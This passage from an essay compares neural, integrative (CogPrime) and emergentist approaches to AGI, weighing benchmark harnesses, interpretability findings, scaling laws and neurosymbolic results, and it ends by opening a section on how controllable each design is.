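The experts all have the same form, and gradient descent trains them and the router together on the same loss. PLN and MOSES, by contrast, work in different ways, and either can take over a problem when the other stops making progress. A router doesn't switch experts because one has failed to make progress. The experts may not divide the work by subject either. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's router assigned experts in much the same way for biology and philosophy papers, and that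 its choices seemed to follow syntax more than topic.

Experts in other models may specialise more. Even then, the division of labour would have come from training, and the designers would still have supplied only one learning algorithm.

### How much does the harness contribute?

A model's harness is the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls, and it can greatly affect what the same network achieves. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A system gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

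ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two harnesses in September 2026. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results are:

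| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap ranges from about 36 points to about 80. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for a high-effort run compared with about $41,000 for the Standard harness. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

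OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

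These experiments show that a benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness. They don't show that the harness does the reasoning, since the adapter contains no planner, logic or simulation of the games and simply gives Astra back its own earlier work. OpenAI also says it trains its models to operate with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something the network has learned to rely on.

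ARC Prize switched on retained reasoning and compaction together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how much other companies' models would gain. The agent-software vendor Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test, but ARC Prize has not verified this. Networks also still differ in performance when they have a good harness. Sol scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, though on a different set of games from those in the table.

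ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. In other games it wrote its own search algorithms and planners. The result looks like a small integrative system, with specialised processes that share a model of the game. However, the network created these processes as needed, without a human designer choosing them, and could create different ones for the next game.

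None of this establishes general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

### A shared workspace that nobody designed

CogPrime's algorithms interact through the AtomSpace, and ECAN keeps a small part of it in focus. There is now evidence that training can produce something with a similar function inside a single network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for a shared workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. The theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all these processors can read. The paper tested only whether language models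 have such a workspace, and took no position on whether they have experiences.

For each piece of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The researchers wanted to know which words a given pattern in this list inclines the model to produce, either immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

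J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a pattern by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging picks out the words that a pattern generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than those it happens to lead to in one sentence. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the set of patterns that can be formed by combining a few of these word directions.

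The lens reveals words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contain "spider". When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 coming to the top at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

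One such pattern can also serve many purposes. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked poorly with numbers.

The researchers then tested which tasks need the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked. When they suppressed the most active J-space patterns, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to near zero. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write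 out its working, presumably because the text held what the J-space otherwise would. Given that result, Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is rather too strong.

The J-space also has some of the structure the theory predicts. It appears about a third of the way through the layers, and patterns for the next word replace it near the end. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model was given a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, close to the seven items Goertzel cites for human short-term memory. Some attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another, specialise in relaying J-space patterns. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in it fell from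 54% to 9%.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from several outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. They differ over how far the comparison with global workspace theory goes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark and emphasise that the workspace emerged because it was useful, although nothing in the initial architecture or the training required it. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some patterns are privileged, but think these might still reach the rest of the network by many unrelated routes instead of forming one unified workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the finding isn't limited to Claude.

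The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single item of the model's vocabulary, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also didn't find self-contained modules around the J-space, which matters most for the comparison with CogPrime.

The study only partly answers whether designers have to supply an architecture. The designers of LIDA built a global workspace by hand, while Claude seems to have acquired many of a workspace's functions by learning to predict text, since the J-space is already there before any later training. This weakens the argument that a shared format for knowledge has to come from an engineer. But engineers did supply the residual stream, a common channel that every layer can use, and training only had to find a good way to use it. The study also doesn't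 show that training produces distinct reasoning processes that help one another when they get stuck, which cognitive synergy requires. And the workspace doesn't preserve a plan from one session to the next, so an agent still depends on its harness for that.

### Two architectures designed on purpose

Some researchers prefer to specify the structure around a network. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a framework called CoALA, which drew on older architectures such as Soar. A CoALA agent has a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The action may affect the outside world or be internal, such as retrieving or storing a memory.

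Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, fits the framework well. It used GPT-4 to write small programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe, saved the ones that worked to a library, and retrieved them for later tasks.

CoALA's types of memory resemble CogPrime's, but CogPrime assigns a different algorithm to each kind of knowledge. In a typical CoALA agent, one language model proposes actions, evaluates them and writes the memories. CoALA therefore combines several types of memory more than several algorithms. Its separate evaluation step also matters less now that developers train models to weigh alternatives as they reason.

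Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went much further in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He divided an agent into six modules:

- Perception turns sensory data into a compact description of the present situation.
- A world model predicts how that description will change after a possible action.
- A cost module scores predicted situations. Part of it is fixed, like hunger or pain, and part learns to predict future costs.
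- An actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted situations.
- A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The world model predicts descriptions instead of images, so it doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta tested part of this design with *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a network on more than a million hours of video and then trained a predictor on about 62 hours of video from robots. To choose a movement, the system predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, kept the movements whose outcomes best matched a picture of the goal, generated similar ones and repeated the process. MOSES searches for programs in a broadly similar way. Robots controlled by V-JEPA 2 could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with success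 rates of about 65% to 80%, but people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals for these longer tasks.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues trained the perception and prediction networks together directly from images. The model has only about 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models that relied on large pretrained networks, though only in fairly simple simulated tasks. This is useful progress on two of the six modules. Neither project includes the configurator, the module that would make the design general, so that part is still a proposal.

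LeCun's modules interact more closely than CoALA's. The actor can use the world model to evaluate an unfinished plan and improve it before acting, and Goertzel considers this kind of help during a search essential. But gradient descent would train nearly all the modules, so the design is integrative in structure but close to single-algorithm in how it learns.

### The case for each label

Current systems can be called single-algorithm mainly because most of their general ability comes from one trained network. Astra achieved its 99.9% without a code interpreter. If OpenAI removed the network, the remaining software couldn't play any of the games. Reasoning text, summaries and parallel copies all involve running a trained network again, and in PRO-LONG the network wrote even the specialised programs. Training by one algorithm can produce many procedures, as it did in the small networks that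 learned to add on a circle.

One argument for calling today's leading AI systems integrative is that people use them with other tools. A coding agent with a search engine, an interpreter and a set of tests can find facts newer than its training data, calculate exactly and discover mistakes that the network alone would miss. It can get help at almost every step of a long search, because it can run its tests after every small change and has learned to translate its ideas into code easily. Goertzel might still object that these tools are black boxes, which exchange finished requests and results, but that objection is weaker than it was in 2012.

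The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), warns against crediting Astra with abilities that OpenAI has demonstrated across several systems. Its example is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which a more capable internal model produced and Astra then formalised and checked. Someone who counts the two models as one integrative system can fairly credit that system with the proof, but not Astra alone.

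"Single-algorithm" is still the better label for the part that makes these agents general. A compiler or a search engine is too narrow to count as a second general algorithm. When the network fails to produce a useful next step, no other part of a typical agent can produce one.

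## Which design performs better as computing power grows?

The networks at the centre of today's agents get much of their ability from scale. Their developers trained them on far more text, with far more computing power, than anyone could have used in 2012. So far, single-algorithm designs have gained the most from cheaper computing. It is less clear whether they would gain the most in principle, because nobody seems to have given an integrative or emergentist design a comparable budget.

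### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for expecting this result. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective by a large margin. He argued that computing power is roughly fixed during a project of a few years, so adding human knowledge seems like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets so much cheaper that a simpler method overtakes one built on human knowledge. The added knowledge can also complicate the program and make it harder to use more computing.

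Sutton gives four cases. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models in the 1970s beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

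The cases relied on more human knowledge than the summary implies. IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using roughly 8,000 features that its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Sutton himself says that vision networks keep the idea of convolution, a human-designed step that applies the same small filter all over an image. Rodney Brooks, who designed the layered robots, replied within days in a post called *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and collecting data. All four fields also had plenty of data or exact rules for a simulator, which many other problems lack.

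Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, but he doesn't say that a mind should contain only one algorithm. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used both search and learning. Its network alone had an Elo rating of about 3,055, and adding search raised the rating to 5,185. A 400-point gap corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

Search benefits from learned guidance because extra computing power alone extends it slowly. With ten options at every step, a thousandfold increase in computing power extends an exhaustive search by only three steps. If a learned guide cuts the options to three, as in the earlier PLN example, the same increase adds about six steps.

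Much of CogPrime therefore seems compatible with Sutton's argument. MOSES searches for programs and learns from the results, PLN searches through inferences and can learn which ones tend to succeed, and ECAN learns its association links. But Sutton also says that designers should stop building in simple ways to think about space, objects and other agents, and CogPrime's Newtonian physics simulator and separate formats for six kinds of memory look like what he warns against. Whether his argument counts against CogPrime depends on how much those choices constrain what the system can learn. The formats may save a great deal of training if they work like convolution, but they will eventually hold the system back if they work like a list of phonemes.

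Artificial evolution should do well by Sutton's standard because it is a search method that assumes very little. But in the Avida experiments, a hard operation evolved only when easier ones also earned rewards, which suggests that a lack of useful environments can limit artificial evolution before a lack of computing power does.

Language models only partly fit Sutton's view. They learn at a huge scale, but from text that people wrote, whereas he wants agents to learn mostly from their own experience.

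Goertzel accepts what he calls the weak form of the lesson, that general intelligence needs a lot of computing power. He told Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that most people in his field already knew this. He rejects the strong form, that scale is all anyone needs. For example, a network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and he doesn't expect more computing power to fix this without a better learning algorithm. Sutton's essay allows for better learning algorithms, so he and Goertzel disagree less about this than about how much else designers should build into a system.

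### What scaling laws measure

For neural networks, researchers can do more than point to history, because they can train the same design at many sizes and plot the results. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

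Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79, which cuts it by 21%. Halving the term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With their other estimates (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), the formula gives:

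L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the parameters alone would lower the loss by about 0.018, less than 1% of the total. Adding data would have helped more. The main practical lesson in 2022 was that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used about the same training computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and outperformed it.

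In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph and found that the published estimates fitted it poorly and had implausibly narrow margins of error. Their own fit put α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37. With these values, doubling the parameters still cuts the parameter term by about 21%, but doubling the data cuts the data term by 22% instead of 18%.

The formula is now mostly of historical interest. It covers one round of training on text, whereas developers have since added reinforcement learning and long reasoning at run time. It also predicts loss, and a small improvement in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do or with almost no change. But it gave developers a reason to expect a return before they paid for a larger model.

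In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 post recruiting for his new organisation, Goertzel says that the scaling curve has flattened over two generations of models, and that ten times the computation now yields roughly a twofold improvement on benchmark tasks. He gives no source. The 2022 formula also predicted diminishing returns. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in computation evenly, so that parameters and data each grow about 3.2 times, the formula's two reducible terms shrink by only about 32% and 28%. A real slowdown would mean smaller reductions than these. Since he wrote the post, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 has risen from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same standard harness, though OpenAI hasn't said how much of the gain came from extra computing.

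Some investors share Goertzel's doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have ample funding to try other approaches.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for CogPrime, Hyperon or artificial life. One reason is that these systems have no equivalent of the loss, a single number that measures how well a language model predicts held-out text and changes smoothly as the model grows. To measure whether Hyperon improves with ten times as many servers and a larger AtomSpace, a team would first have to choose tasks on which a small version gets a measurable score. Goertzel and Wigmore doubted that an unfinished system would get one. Researchers in artificial life can count new organisms or behaviours, but such counts don't measure intelligence.

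A system with more than one algorithm can still have a scaling curve. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Hex on boards of different sizes. Performance followed a regular curve, and each tenfold increase in training let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search during play. Hyperon's developers would need one clear score and a design they could shrink, as Jones had.

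### What integration costs

The work of connecting components grows faster than the number of components. If every pair needs its own interface, n components need n(n − 1)/2 interfaces, or 15 for six components and 66 for twelve. The number of possible combinations of settings grows even faster. With three possible settings for each component, six components have 729 combinations and twelve have 531,441. Changing one component may also change which setting is best for another.

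A shared memory, the standard answer to this problem, solves only part of it. If all twelve components read and write Atoms, the designers need twelve connections to the AtomSpace instead of 66 translators, but components that share a format may still use it differently. In PLN, confidence measures the amount of evidence. A vision network might write 0.9 into the same field to represent a 90% probability that an object is a block, and PLN could then draw the wrong conclusion. Cognitive synergy also requires processes to use one another's intermediate results, so the designers still have to think about many of the 66 pairs.

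Current chips add another disadvantage. They are fast when they apply the same operation to large blocks of neighbouring numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it must perform about 295 operations on each byte it reads. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about 2 billion operations and moves about 6 million bytes, or 333 operations per byte, which is enough to keep the chip fully occupied.

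By contrast, a program that follows links through a knowledge graph looks up an Atom, does a small calculation, and only then can determine which Atom to look up next. If it performs one operation per byte, it leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, even before accounting for Atoms scattered across memory.

The slow part then limits the whole system. If a robot spends 80% of its computing time on a neural network and 20% on graph reasoning, a chip that runs the network 100 times faster reduces the total time to 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of the original. The whole computation runs about 4.8 times faster, and no further improvement to the network could make it more than five times faster. OpenCog's developers rebuilt it as Hyperon partly because the old version was slow compared with neural network software.

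Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Chips suited to neural networks took decades to arrive. Goertzel wants computing infrastructure designed for AGI from the start, instead of machines built for multiplying matrices, and his team is building some of the software. Hooker's argument makes it reasonable to doubt that graph-based designs have been tested fairly, but it isn't a strong reason to pay for new chips before such a design has produced impressive results on existing ones.

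The third disadvantage is that CogPrime is harder to train as a whole. Gradient descent calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, which works only if a small change in a weight produces a small change in the result. PLN's deduction formula mostly meets this condition, but the choice of which inference to try or which program to keep does not, because it jumps from one option to another. So when the agent's block staircase falls, no single calculation can determine whether CogPrime should adjust its perception, its estimate of sturdiness or its building program. ECAN passes currency back to the Atoms that contributed to a success, but this is much cruder than gradient descent.

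Developers have found ways to reduce this problem. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improved on the network's choice of move, and the network then learned to imitate the improved choice. Reinforcement learning can likewise train a language model to use a compiler without calculating anything about the compiler's internal workings. In both cases, though, one network does nearly all the learning and adapts to a component that stays fixed. CogPrime has several learning processes that change at once, so each would have to keep adapting to the others.

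### Geometry with and without a language model

AlphaGeometry is one of the clearest tests of whether two algorithms combined can do more than either alone. Trieu Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *Nature* in January 2024. It combines a symbolic engine, which applies the rules of geometry and some algebra, with a language model trained on about 100 million artificial theorems and proofs.

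The engine first derives everything it can from the diagram. If it hasn't reached the goal, the language model adds something to the diagram, usually a new point, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. The engine can easily check this argument, but its rules don't generate D.

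The team tested the system on 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students:

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Earlier algebraic program (Wu's method) | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
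| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

This is good evidence for something like cognitive synergy. When the engine gets stuck, the model suggests a step that the engine can't find, and the engine then does the exact reasoning that the model can't do reliably. The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a general language model of the time was a poor substitute for one trained for the job. The system also kept most of its advantage with much less search, solving 21 problems when it pursued eight lines of construction at a time instead of 512.

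Later work makes the network look less essential. In 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues found that Wu's method could solve 15 of the 30 problems, and that combining it with the symbolic engine solved 21 without any neural network. Adding AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. In late 2025, Boyan Duan and colleagues reported solving 28 on ordinary processors, using better hand-written rules for adding points. Hand-built knowledge had overtaken learning on this test, the reverse of the pattern the Bitter Lesson describes. But these researchers could study the 30 problems and AlphaGeometry's results, and Euclidean geometry, unlike most problems a general intelligence would face, has a small, known set of rules.

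### From proof checkers to plain language

Progress went in a different direction on the full Olympiad, which covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics as well as geometry. In July 2024, DeepMind entered two hybrid systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof combined a neural network with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

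A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the human time limit, without a proof checker. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental language model after three former medallists graded its proofs.

Several confounds make it hard to conclude from this comparison that scaled-up networks had made the hybrid unnecessary. The two contests had different problems, the systems used different underlying models, and the companies didn't disclose how much computing power they used. The formal systems also had a harder job, because in Lean a program must justify every detail, while human graders accept ordinary mathematical prose. Formal methods improved too. In 2025, ByteDance and Harmonic both reported Lean-based systems that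 proved five of the six problems, though ByteDance's needed extra time after the contest to do so.

The results show that a language model no longer needs a proof checker to reach gold-medal level, but a checker is still valuable when a proof is too long or too important to take on trust. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems, according to the AGI Society. OpenAI still had Astra formalise and check its proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

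### A cheap symbolic solver

AlexNot is an attempt to see how far a program can get without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger applied it to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the coloured-grid puzzles that researchers had used to test neural cellular automata. Like MOSES, AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find short programs that fit the examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search. People can read the resulting programs.

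AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They conclude that combining neural and symbolic methods works better than using either alone.

AlexNot probably added about 3.9 points to NVARC's score, or roughly five puzzles out of 120. This estimate compares the combined score with the 27.64% that NVARC had scored on the public leaderboard. The combined score is probably from the public leaderboard too, because Kaggle reveals private scores only after a competition closes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives NVARC 24.03% on the private puzzles that decided the prizes. Measured from that score, the gain would be 7.5 points, but the two leaderboards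 use different puzzles (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026).

If the two solvers succeeded independently at their separate rates, and a perfect judge chose between their answers, together they would score about 37%. The lower actual score suggests that AlexNot mostly solved puzzles NVARC could already solve, that it did worse on the hidden puzzles, or that combining the systems lost some correct answers.

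Adding another neural solver to NVARC might have helped as much as adding AlexNot did. NVARC itself combines two neural methods, according to ARC Prize. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that one network with 75 million weights scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and a group of eight scored about 22%. That gain of about five points involved no symbolic solver. But a weak system is easier to improve than a strong one, so this gain doesn't show that AlexNot was useless to NVARC. A fair test would replace AlexNot with an equally strong neural solver and change nothing else.

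Case and Danger self-published the paper, and other researchers still need to replicate the work. The low cost is still impressive, as is Cognizant's result, which took just over four hours of training and testing on one chip. Both used designs unusually well suited to small coloured grids. Large language models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, including about 77% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but at a vastly greater cost per puzzle. AlexNot's price gives little indication of how its score would grow with a larger budget.

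A method that learns from its own search may make better use of greater computing power. One example is SOAR, which won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards and is unrelated to the cognitive architecture of the same name. In SOAR, a language model proposes programs, an evolutionary process selects and improves them, and the model then trains on the record of that search. SOAR solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written language for describing the puzzles. It resembles MOSES with a language model in place of the statistical model, and both the language model and the evolutionary search can benefit from more computing power.

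A robotics study found a larger advantage for a hybrid design. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised pure neural networks for decades, describes a Tufts University study in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. However, the puzzle has simple, exact rules that make it ideal for a planner, so a messy kitchen would be a better test of whether the advantage carries over to ordinary tasks.

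In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neural-symbolic, not because of scaling. He points to leaked source code with a central file of 3,167 lines and 486 branch points. Goertzel similarly points to the hundreds of thousands of lines of code around the model. But the amount of code doesn't show how much it contributes. Measuring that would require running an older model in the new software and a newer model in the old software.

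### Goertzel's judgement of neural networks

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2022, Goertzel defended his view that deep neural networks were fundamentally unsuited to human-level AGI. He thought they stored huge numbers of specific patterns and combined them cleverly, without forming concise abstractions. Learning theory links such abstractions to the ability to generalise, so he expected the networks to fail on problems unlike their training data.

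One of Goertzel's examples came from Marcus. A language model was asked how to get a large table through a small door, and it suggested cutting the table with a table saw. A table saw is a saw built into a table, not a tool for sawing tables. Goertzel thought the model was following associations between words, with no model of the world behind them. He didn't blame a lack of information, since the training data almost certainly included descriptions of table saws.

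Goertzel called himself a moderate who saw neural networks as a significant component of an AGI. He correctly expected chatbots to fool an average person in a short conversation within a few years. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who talked to GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Neural networks worked badly for decades until computers and data sets became large enough, and Goertzel expected logic, evolutionary learning and other old methods to start working well in the same way.

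Later results count against his objection about abstraction. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, such as the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of its moving parts. A system that only retrieved specific patterns should have struggled with games it had never seen.

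Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this a vindication of symbolic world models, though he added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was and that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system worked. If these notes made the difference, Marcus was right that symbols help. But no engineer wrote the symbols for each game, so the result also fits Sutton's advice to give systems methods of discovery and let them make the discoveries themselves.

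Goertzel's conclusion has changed less than the evidence has. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, he called it a big step, "But Not Exactly Towards AGI". He told Shapira in 2026 that language models could be a valuable part of an AGI but not its centre. He compares them to an oracle that a main cognitive process would consult. His main complaint now is that developers freeze a model's weights after training and use external memory to make up for the lack of further learning, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works.

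This objection is more precise than the one about shallow patterns and easier to test. Researchers could give an agent months of new work and see whether it improves as much as a person would without losing older skills. If an agent did so with frozen weights and good notes, that would be evidence against Goertzel's view. His 2022 position was harder to test because he allowed for networks that developers improved by adding other architectures, and he can describe almost any successful agent that way.

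After trying Astra, Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He still found no creative spark in it. This is one expert's impression, and a machine that could do anything Goertzel can do would satisfy many definitions of AGI. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that even the first large language models were general, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that users can ask them for almost anything. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives scrutiny, it will be harder to argue that large networks lack creativity, although a different model, not Astra, found the proof.

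Goertzel also leads the AGI Society, which published an assessment of Astra on 10 September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, had said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of an AGI era. Neither had given a definition or a test. The Society compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades, and said the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

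The results the Society collected are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had tested Astra directly. The Society also included a list of ten very different tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. That standard doesn't depend on how a system works, so Goertzel's team could try the same ten tasks with OmegaClaw.

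## Which design is easiest to control?

A system could pass all ten of those tasks and still do things that nobody wanted. How well people can control it is a separate matter from how capable it is, and it breaks down into four tests:

1. Can people set the goal that the system actually pursues?
2. Can they read its state, meaning what it currently believes, wants and plans?
3. Can they correct one part without disturbing the rest?
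4. Can they predict what the whole system will do in a situation that nobody has tried?

These tests can't be applied equally to the three designs. Huge numbers of people have used language models, so the models' failures are well known. Nobody has completed CogPrime, and no emergentist system has been intelligent enough to need much control. Any comparison therefore has to set the plans for CogPrime against the record of language models in use.

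### Goals that people can read

CogPrime stores its top-level goals as Atoms, so an operator could list them, check how much of ECAN's currency each one holds, and follow the links from a subgoal back to the goal it serves. No trained neural network offers such a direct way to inspect goals.

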